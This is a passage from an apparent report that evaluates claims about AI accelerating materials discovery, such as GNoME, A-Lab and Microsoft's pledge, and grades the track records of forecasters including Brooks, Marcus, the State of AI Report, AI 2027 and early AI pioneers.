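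Chemists then have to make the crystal, often by grinding and heating powders, and identify it, usually from the pattern in which it scatters X-rays. Next they measure whether it does anything useful, such as carrying lithium ions in a battery. Finally, a manufacturer has to produce it in quantity at a reasonable cost, and customers have to design products around it. A material reaches the capability threshold when chemists measure a useful property, but it doesn't reach the product threshold until it is manufactured. The whole path typically takes 10 to 20 years or more, according to the National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023). Lithium-ion batteries took about 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide use.

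### The Materials Genome Initiative

In June 2011 President Obama launched the Materials Genome Initiative, a US programme to bring new materials into use faster by combining computer models, experiments and shared data. Its founding white paper described an opportunity to do this "at least twice as fast as possible today" and far more cheaply, but set no deadline. The initiative now promises on its website to be twice as fast "compared to traditional methods". This is a different test, because a single company could pass it by developing one alloy quickly, even if the rest of industry were no faster than in 2011.

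If development used to take 10 to 20 years, the aim of doubling its speed implied that materials begun in 2011 would reach the market between 2016 and 2021. That period has passed, but nobody seems to have measured whether materials in general now arrive twice as fast. A report hosted by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the agencies involved, proposed a framework for measuring time to market and tried it on two cases. It warned that the time varies greatly by material, use and industry. *High-tech infrastructure and economic growth* (Scott, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) studied the programme's potential economic impact rather than its actual results.

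By 2023 the participating agencies had invested more than $1 billion, and the National Academies still described doubling the speed as a goal to be reached. Their committee examined the National Science Foundation's part of the programme and praised its research, but found that only around 10% of the projects the foundation funded in 2021 had strong enough links to industry to give them a clear path to manufacture.

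Supporters point to individual successes. NIST reports that General Electric developed new jet-engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15, and that the metals in Apple watches were ready for market in about two years. James Warren, who directs the programme, said in the ACerS Bulletin article *Materials Genome Initiative 10 years later* (2021) that he thought one aerospace company had cut the time from about 30 years to 18 months. General Electric's development was 1.7 times as fast as usual, short of the promised doubling, while the aerospace company's would be 20 times as fast. We can't infer the typical gain from such examples, because a company that tried the new methods and saved no time is unlikely to advertise it.

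Friedersdorf and Warren (2025), in *Accelerating Materials Innovation*, also rely on case studies, including alloys for a US Navy aircraft and for coins. Both help run the programme, but they openly acknowledge its limits. It has succeeded most where the theory and software were already mature, above all in metals, where engineers have been improving one modelling method for 50 years. The methods also work best when the new material is similar to a familiar one. In the same month, another article from the National Academy of Engineering still gave a figure of 15 to more than 20 years for the traditional route.

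There is no way to tell whether industry as a whole met the programme's aim. A few alloys probably did, though this was due more to decades of physics and measurement than to modern AI.

### GNoME's millions of crystals

DeepMind built Graph Networks for Materials Exploration (GNoME) to find stable crystals by calculation. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers generated more than a billion candidates, many by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network predicted which ones would be stable, density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked the most promising, and the results became training data for the next round. After six rounds, more than 80% of the predictions the network made from a crystal's structure passed the DFT check, up from less than 6%. That percentage measures agreement between two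 kinds of calculation, so it doesn't show how often the crystals could be made in a laboratory.

| GNoME's count | What it means | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | Crystals more stable than any mixture of previously known competitors | Computed stability |
| 381,000 | Crystals that stay stable when the new ones also compete with one another | Computed stability |
| 736 | Crystals that match ones other laboratories made independently | Synthesis |

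The 736 matches are good evidence that many of the predictions are right. The other laboratories made those crystals without GNoME's help, so the matches don't show that it sped anything up. Chemists had tried to make very few of the remaining 99.8%, so the lack of matches doesn't mean those predictions failed.

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, told the public that the 2.2 million crystals were equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. They don't show the calculation, but they write that computational methods had found 28,000 stable materials over the previous decade. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. It is fairer to count only the 381,000 that remained stable when compared with one another, which would take about 136 years. Both estimates cover only finding crystals by calculation, not making or testing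 them.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the published list as experimental chemists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. About 11% of the entries contain highly radioactive elements, such as actinium and plutonium, which makes most of them impractical. Many others show nearly identical atoms in separate, fixed positions in the crystal when they would really be mixed. Terbium and samarium, for example, have the same charge and almost the same size, so they would mix at random at furnace temperatures. DFT at absolute zero leaves out this mixing and puts them in separate positions, so a familiar crystal with two interchangeable metals can enter the list as a new structure.

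Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a known counterpart for each in the main database of inorganic crystals. A sample of ten can't rule out that as many as a quarter of the entries, nearly 100,000 crystals, have no counterpart. Cheetham and Seshadri accepted that the approach was sound and the proposed compositions were credible. They objected most to the word "materials", which chemists usually reserve for compounds with a demonstrated use. DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims. The calculations have held up reasonably well, but they do not justify Merchant and Cubuk's statement that GNoME had multiplied the number of "technologically viable materials".

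### The A-Lab dispute

The Berkeley laboratory, A-Lab, tried to make predicted compounds. Software proposed recipes from published experiments, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine learning interpreted the X-ray patterns. If a recipe yielded too little of the target, the software tried another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts over 17 days, a success rate of 71%, according to Chemistry World.

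Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. In many cases, known substances or mixtures of them explained the X-ray pattern better than the target compound did. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME's list. Leeman and colleagues were still impressed that robots could complete the whole cycle without human help.

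Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues at Berkeley later reanalysed the patterns by hand. Their *Author Correction* confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They removed another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and explained that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. The article is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, with "inorganic" replacing "novel", but an archived copy under the new title still has a summary line about 41 novel compounds.

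The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%. Szymanski and colleagues count an attempt as successful if it produces the target with its atoms either in order or partly mixed, while Leeman and colleagues wanted proof that the atoms were in the order that would make the material new. The laboratory could therefore have made most of its targets without discovering any new material. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* supports the critics on novelty. It compares all 43 products, including two that needed human help, with the crystal database and lists a close match for every one. However, a close match can differ by one element, which sometimes changes a material's properties.

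The failures help in judging forecasts based on computed stability. Eleven of the 17 failed targets reacted too slowly, and a few were probably unstable materials that had been wrongly calculated to be stable. Decomposition energy did not clearly predict which of the 57 targets the laboratory could make, though nearly all of them were close to the threshold for stability or below it. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked. At A-Lab's pace, one laboratory could attempt about 1,200 targets a year and would need roughly 300 years to try every crystal on GNoME's shorter list.

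### Autonomous laboratories and products in 2026

Governments are building more of these laboratories. FedTech's *AI Goes Deep Ep. 1*, a 2026 podcast with Warren, mentions $400 million of new federal laboratory capacity and discusses why big manufacturers still haven't adopted the methods. *Overcoming Roadblocks for Implementing AI/ML Methods for Materials Advancement* (Warren, Tavazza and colleagues, 2026) reviews the remaining barriers to industrial use. In June 2026 NIST identified two gaps in manufacturing generally, one between a laboratory demonstration and a prototype, and one between a prototype and commercial production, which often needs expensive plants.

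It is hard to find a product on sale that contains a crystal first predicted by a neural network. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, contrasts the millions of predicted structures with the several hundred that laboratories had made by the time the predictions were published. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, blame scarce data and difficult synthesis, and argue that AI needs to be combined with chemists' knowledge. The lack of products after three years does not count against GNoME, since even development at twice the traditional speed would take five to ten years.

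### Microsoft's 250 years

When Microsoft launched a chemistry platform in June 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the goal was to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into the next 25, according to Microsoft's *Azure Quantum Elements aims to compress 250 years of chemistry*. A year later, Fierce Sensors noted in *Microsoft puts new tools in the hands of chemical scientists* that the first of the 25 years was over. But in *Empowering every scientist with AI-augmented scientific discovery* (2024), Microsoft again promised to fit 250 years into "the next 25", which, taken literally, moves the end from 2048 to 2049.

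The date matters less than the lack of a unit for measuring progress. Nobody can count years of progress in chemistry, or know what chemists would have achieved by 2273 without Microsoft. Even with a perfect measure, the early years would tell us little. At a constant growth rate, the pace of chemistry would have to increase by about 16% a year to fit 250 years of progress into 25, ending at 37 times its original speed. On that schedule, chemists would have made only about four and a half years' worth of progress in the three and a half years to December 2026.

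In January 2024, Microsoft announced that it had worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to screen 32 million candidate materials and had used one in a prototype battery that could need up to 70% less lithium. The properties of that one material have been measured, but a single prototype is weak evidence for a tenfold acceleration of an entire science.

| Promise | Deadline | Verdict, December 2026 | What would make it checkable |
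|---|---|---|---|
| Materials Genome Initiative (2011): twice as fast, at a fraction of the cost | None | Undecidable | Typical time from first synthesis to first sale, for materials begun before and after 2011 |
| DeepMind (2023): stable crystals that could power future technologies | None | Undecidable | A named product and a year |
| Microsoft (2023): 250 years of progress in 25 | 2048 | Undecidable | An agreed yearly measure of progress in chemistry |

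Dated forecasts about materials are rare. Gartner's forecast for 2025 covered materials as well as drugs, but nobody keeps a worldwide count of new materials and how people found them. The critics of GNoME and A-Lab gave no dates. The field therefore has no meaningful hit rate for optimists or pessimists. Counting its vague promises as misses would be unfair, but leaving them out of a tally across fields favours people whose predictions were too vague to be proved wrong.

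### The disowned MIT paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a working paper that seemed to provide the missing measurement of AI's effect on materials research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large, unnamed US company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in randomly chosen groups. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17%. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, publicly praised the work.

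The paper appeared to trace AI's benefits from the laboratory almost to the market, which neither GNoME nor A-Lab had done. It also appeared to compare similar scientists with and without AI, so optimists could treat it as much stronger evidence than a success story chosen by a company. But readers didn't know the name of the company that the data came from, so they couldn't check the data with it.

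In early 2025 a computer scientist told Acemoglu and Autor of doubts about the work, and they took those doubts to MIT. In May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. MIT did not publish details of its review, citing student privacy.

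Readers should now disregard the reported gains, but losing that evidence is not a reason to think AI fails to speed up materials research. Someone who thought a large gain 50% likely before reading the paper and 80% likely afterward should return to 50%, and go lower only if other evidence supports doing so.

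## Forecasters who publish and grade their own lists

We know about most of the promises about cars, hospitals, drugs and materials because reporters, critics or investors repeated them. Nobody knows how many similar promises came true and were then forgotten. A few forecasters avoid this problem by publishing a whole list on one day and grading it every year. They can't quietly drop the failures, so readers can work out what share of the predictions came true and check each grade against the original prediction.

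Most of these forecasters grade themselves, which is a drawback because someone who has argued for years that AI is moving slowly, or quickly, will tend to settle doubtful cases in favour of that view. Forecasters also choose what goes on the list, and may leave out the most important development.

### Rodney Brooks's list

Rodney Brooks is the best-known pessimist to keep such a list. He formerly directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050.

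Brooks expected a long wait for anything that existed only as an idea or a prototype, and faster progress where companies already sold something similar. Even then, he allowed for slow adoption. Engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by 1996. Brooks would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried at most about a fifth of traffic.

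His list has 43 entries and 53 dates, because some entries have more than one date. One date has no label, and the other 52 each have one of three kinds of label.

| Form | Meaning | Wrong if | Number of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier than (NET) | It will not happen before that year | It happens sooner | 36 |
| By | It will happen by that year | It has not happened by then | 10 |
| Not in my lifetime (NIML) | It will not happen before 2050 | It happens before 2050 | 6 |

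About four in five of the dates can therefore be wrong only if progress is faster than Brooks expected.

Brooks has now graded his list eight times. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he concluded that his forecasts had "held up pretty well" but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik reached a similarly favourable view in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), though he relied largely on Brooks's own grades.

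In mid-2026 Brooks decided to stop reprinting the long tables. In Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he settled seven forecasts before their dates and left 19 open, including five marked "not in my lifetime". Six of the seven said that something would not happen before 2027 or 2028:

- electric cars reach 30% of US car sales
- a major city closes a district to human drivers
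- driverless taxis serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities
- robots carry parcels from the van into the house
- robots give elderly people several kinds of physical help
- paying customers regularly fly into orbit

Brooks counts all six as correct. He concedes that his seventh prediction, that tourists would be making short spaceflights more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic.

The taxi forecast is probably the least safe of the six. Brooks expected Waymo to serve ten cities by the end of 2026 and argued that it could not grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. Waymo had reached 14 or 15 by the autumn, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold, which is still unlikely in one year. The wording could also cause a dispute, because one Waymo service covers Phoenix, Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, which are all among the 100 biggest US cities.

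### Three of Brooks's forecasts, graded again

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's view | Verdict on the 2018 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Correct, but he doubts it will happen before 2050 | Met |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off point | Not before 2032 | Not contradicted, because remote staff help the cars | Missed for a working service, still open for a profitable one |
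| Popular press stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Correct | Partly met at best |

Waymo served three cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end, and passed ten in 2026. If 2025 was Brooks's guess at when a service would reach ten cities, he was about a year too optimistic. But he also specified that the same cars would be used with human drivers at other times. No service operates that way, and Brooks now thinks none is likely to before 2050, which would make his forecast at least 25 years too optimistic.

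His forecast about when passengers could choose their own pick-up point is harder for him to defend. In 2018 he imagined that the first driverless taxis would stop only at marked places, like buses. He thought a service that could collect people anywhere, even within a limited area, would not come before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He objects that remote staff intervene when the cars get stuck, and that the cars often don't stop where he wants.

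Waymo's cars do sometimes rely on remote help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars at dark traffic lights requested confirmation from staff at once that waiting cars blocked junctions. But Brooks's 2018 list did not rule out remote help. He wrote in his first review, a year later, that nobody could be operating the car remotely, and Waymo's staff advise the cars rather than steer them. Brooks has also dropped the objection about remote help for the 50-city forecast, which he expects to hold either way. He believed that the cars needed help every few miles, whereas California's figures for stopped cars suggest about once every 200 miles.

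In a Hacker News discussion of Brooks's previous review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter complained that he had defined self-driving so vaguely that probably nothing Waymo did would count. Another said a credible scorecard belonged on an independent platform such as Metaculus.

Brooks has a better defence in his original post, where he wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were about sustainable businesses, not demonstrations. No robotaxi service is known to make a profit, so by that standard the forecast is still open. But it was too pessimistic about what passengers would be able to do.

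In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021), Brooks graded as correct his forecast that the press would say the era of deep learning was over. His main evidence was an article in The Economist about AI's limitations, which said that many people felt AI had failed to deliver. He admitted that most coverage was still hype. The grade is generous, because an article about AI's limitations does not say that the era is over. Deep learning's later success doesn't count against him, because he was predicting only what the press would say.

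He was even more generous about a related forecast, that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), he discussed several candidates, including the transformer networks behind large language models, but they all seemed to him to derive from deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else appeared, he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. Two years later he called large language models the next big thing and graded the forecast as correct. Readers can see the change only because he keeps his old reviews online.

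Brooks may have graded another of his forecasts too harshly. He gave 2025 as the date for a widely available conversational agent that kept long-term context and did not fall into recognisable patterns. In January 2026 he called this too optimistic because language models still needed some form of lasting memory. But ChatGPT had been able to draw on a user's past conversations since April 2025, so the forecast was at least partly met.

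In his original list, he predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city would come no earlier than 2022, but his own tables have given the date as 2021 since the January 2022 review. This is probably a copying error and does not change his grade, but it is a good reason to check the original.

### How "no earlier than" dates protect a forecaster

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event comes before the date given. Brooks said that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048. If the first one arrives in 2090, he will have been right, although a forecast of "by 2048" would have been wrong and anyone who planned for 2048 would have been 42 years off. Late dates are also hard to criticise in advance, because only a robot that arrives before 2048 could prove that date too cautious.

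"No earlier than" predictions are easier to get right when the date is near. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. A January 2018 prediction that it would not happen before 2021 had an 86% chance of being right, compared with 60% for "not before 2028" and 19% for "not before 2050". A forecaster can therefore get many near-term predictions of this kind right without knowing much about when the events will happen.

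Brooks has noticed the problem. In 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that freeway lanes for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves would be delayed, since nobody was working on either. He changed the grade for the freeway lanes to "too optimistic". He now considers his dates for people living on Mars wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036.

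When Brooks says he was too optimistic, he is treating his "no earlier than" dates as estimates of when things would happen. This is fair for electric cars, care robots and Mars, but less so for software. His biggest misjudgement was about large language models, which he left off his list. In January 2021 he wrote that the nonsense GPT-3 produced would keep it out of any serious product. Two years later he thought that large language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots*. By January 2026 he was praising the rapid progress of coding assistants built on them. These remarks don't count in his record because they named no dates, but they mattered more for AI than most of the forecasts he scored.

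### The State of AI Report's one-year forecasts

The investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues publish the State of AI Report every autumn. They make up to ten forecasts for the following twelve months and grade the previous year's. According to the State of AI Report (2026), they have graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses.

The percentages they give are correct. The strict hit rate is 33/69, or 48%, with a margin of error of about 12 points because there are so few forecasts. Counting each partial success as half a hit gives (33 + 6.5)/69, or 57%. The latest batch did worst, with two hits, five partial successes and three misses. The hit rate in earlier batches was 53%. A team with that true rate would get two or fewer hits out of ten about 4% of the time, so one such year in eight is not very surprising.

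The team publishes its wording and its reason for each grade in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), and several of the hits look generous:

- In 2021 it predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. It counted a model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters.
- It predicted that AI agents using transformers would surpass human performance in large, rich game environments. It counted two systems that made "progress in this direction".
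- It predicted an AI-generated song in the Billboard top 10 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. It counted a song that reached number 27 in Germany and another that had come out before the forecast.
- It predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The 2024 report broadened this to "acquires or builds", although the team says it never edits the original wording.

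If these four were partial successes, the rates would fall to 42% and 54%.

The one-year horizon both raises and lowers the hit rate. It raises the rate by making forecasts of little change easy to get right, such as the forecast that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. At least five of the 69 forecasts were of this kind, and the team graded four of them as hits and one as a partial success. Without those five, the strict rate would be 45%.

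The short horizon also means that some forecasts count as misses even though they were right about the direction of events. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but chips were central to US export controls by 2022. It also predicted too early that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The forecasts had deadlines, so grading them as misses was correct, but they are weak evidence of how well the same people would forecast over ten years.

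The team also gives no probabilities, so nobody can measure its calibration.

### Gary Marcus's yearly lists

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, sorts his forecasts by confidence. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* (December 2025), he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" forecasts for 2025 as correct. If "high confidence" meant about 90% likely, he was well calibrated.

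But most of those forecasts were easy. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI*, nearly all the high-confidence items are forecasts that some large change would not happen within a year, or that existing conditions would continue. Marcus predicted, for example, that there would be no artificial general intelligence, that AI would replace few if any radiologists, and that driverless cars would serve only a modest number of cities. Some items could hardly fail, such as "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI", which would be true if language models kept making a few embarrassing mistakes. He also cites Brooks in support of his forecasts about robots and driverless cars, so their agreement is not two independent judgements.

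Jessica Taylor, an outside grader, marked one of Marcus's more specific forecasts as correct (Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*). Marcus had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Taylor found most of the forecasts of fast progress for 2025 false, but warned that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect impressive progress in AI.

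*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is a much larger check, which compared 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter with the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus's specific, technical criticisms of AI systems held up best.

Marcus's grades for 2024 are easier to dispute. He considered all seven of his core predictions for that year roughly correct, with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3 model. He had predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, but more than ten companies released one. He had also predicted no massive advance, which he judged by whether a successful GPT-5 appeared. It didn't, but OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who considers those models a massive advance would mark the prediction wrong.

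Marcus does admit some errors. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding. He also found that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and AI 2027

The best-known optimists who grade their own forecasts write scenarios instead of lists. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. Four years later, the blogger Scott Alexander thought it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*).

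Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he is not an independent judge. He also called this one "basically reasonable" rather than scoring it, and people remember it partly because it turned out well. Kokotajlo sometimes expected progress to be slower than it was. He predicted that AI would match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero reached a strong human level in 2022.

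Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published AI 2027 in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Its authors were already well known for forecasting, so readers' interest in the scenario did not depend on its coming true. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared its forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

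| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measurable forecasts had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They averaged by category so that computing power, which grew roughly on schedule and accounts for seven of the 15 forecasts, would not dominate the result. Weighting all 15 forecasts equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

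One of the inputs is uncertain because the forecasters' original graph contained an error. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 66% as fast as the published graph showed, but 104% as fast as the forecasters' model implied.

The AI Futures Project may have graded its scenario too strictly on how much AI speeds up AI research. After publishing the scenario, the group lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up had been in early 2025, partly because a METR trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. The group pointed out that this made the end of 2025 look behind schedule even though AI had improved during the year (AI Futures Project, 2026).

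Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions were on pace, but some were easy to get right. They admit, for instance, that the account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true in April 2025. One reader objected to their grade for the size of the leading company's advantage because they had not said which company was in the lead.

Other critics focused on the dates. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included both AI 2027 and Gary Marcus, and mocked forecasters for revising their timelines "before the ink dried". The criticism is partly unfair, because forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something new. But the title "AI 2027" also misled readers about what the group expected. According to Taylor, the group's rough median at publication for an AI that could outperform the best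 human programmers was 2028, a year later than in the scenario. The 65% figure is therefore based on comparing reality with a faster course of events than the group thought most likely. It also covers only the scenario's first months, and the forecasts for 2027 are still unresolved.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Respondents to a public survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite predicted, on average, that the best system would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence found that her own forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

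In 2026 she made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI capabilities. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, her January forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative. By the summer she also thought she had been wrong to predict that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, though when she reread her forecast, she found its wording more ambiguous than she had assumed.

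## Databases of older predictions and surveys of AI researchers

Brooks, Marcus and Kokotajlo volunteered their forecasts, so their records don't show what AI researchers in general expected. Finding that out requires collecting old statements or surveying the whole field. People have mostly used these methods to study forecasts of human-level AI, but some of the old statements and many of the survey questions were about narrower tasks for which we can now check the forecasts.

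### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and the computer scientist Allen Newell had helped to write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. In their joint talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon made four predictions for the next ten years.

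| Prediction for November 1967 | When it came true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 | Met about 30 years late |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts as important | Met 29 or 59 years late |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Perhaps the 1990s | Undecidable, but probably late |
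| Most psychological theories are computer programs, or statements about them | Not yet | Missed |

The chess date is when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue never held the official title, and Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, argued that it would not have survived the qualifying rounds, because IBM had tuned it to beat Kasparov in particular. That objection could move the date by a few years at most. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon said he had been off by a factor of four. It describes his forecast as being about beating a grandmaster, which is much easier than beating the world champion and which a computer did in 1988.

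For the theorem, the earlier date is when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s that few people outside that branch of algebra had heard of. The later date is November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the far better known Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

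The music prediction doesn't specify which critics would have to be convinced, so no single concert or review could settle it. The 1990s are a reasonable guess for when it came true, because many musicians then admired the imitations of Bach and Chopin that David Cope's software composed. The psychology prediction is often quoted without its ending. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) gives it as saying that theories would be programs "or of qualitative statements", which would cover nearly every theory in psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote more of the sentence, which limits these to statements about the characteristics of programs. They also quote Simon's later view that a program simulating human thought is a theory in the same sense as a physicist's equations, but few psychologists write their theories as programs.

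According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a colleague who knew chess well recalled laughing at Simon's ten-year chess prediction. He also recalled Simon defending such predictions as a way to motivate the field. If that was the purpose, the ten years were partly a target for researchers, and missing it is weaker evidence of what Simon privately expected.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig later forecast the chess date correctly by extending a trend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, they plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and arrived at 1997. They had 30 years of measurements and needed to look only two years ahead. Simon and Newell had no such trend to extend, since the chess programs of 1957 could handle only "the rudiments" of the game.

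### Minsky and the early hype

The most quoted forecast of this period may not be genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. The article quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978.

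Muehlhauser (2016) traced the quotation attributed to Minsky while reviewing early AI forecasts for a philanthropic funder. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey, said that many of the quotations in Darrach's article were imaginary or out of context. The article also had factual errors. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

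Minsky later said that in 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take four to 400 years. But Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying so before 1977. The *Life* quotation, which Minsky denied, therefore doesn't belong in his record, but he still wasn't a cautious forecaster. In his 1967 book, he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is about 30 years, that forecast failed in 1997.

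Muehlhauser concludes that people commonly exaggerate the early hype, although he agrees that it was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. His other main example is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face, so he was not predicting that machines would replace people in every job. His claim about what machines would be able to do was still badly wrong in 1980, even if it allowed for machines that cost more than human workers.

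The mathematician I. J. Good is a clearer case of optimism, because he kept giving dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

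Most of Good's contemporaries were more careful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Assuming that no computer had reached that level by 2022, the last group was right and the majority was too optimistic. However, only about a quarter were nearly as optimistic as people now say the whole field was.

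A few sceptics did well. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said he did not expect "spectacular results" from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. His prediction held for the full two decades. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on AI methods, which Muehlhauser found largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus was criticising particular methods, and Muehlhauser judged his work with hindsight.

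### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

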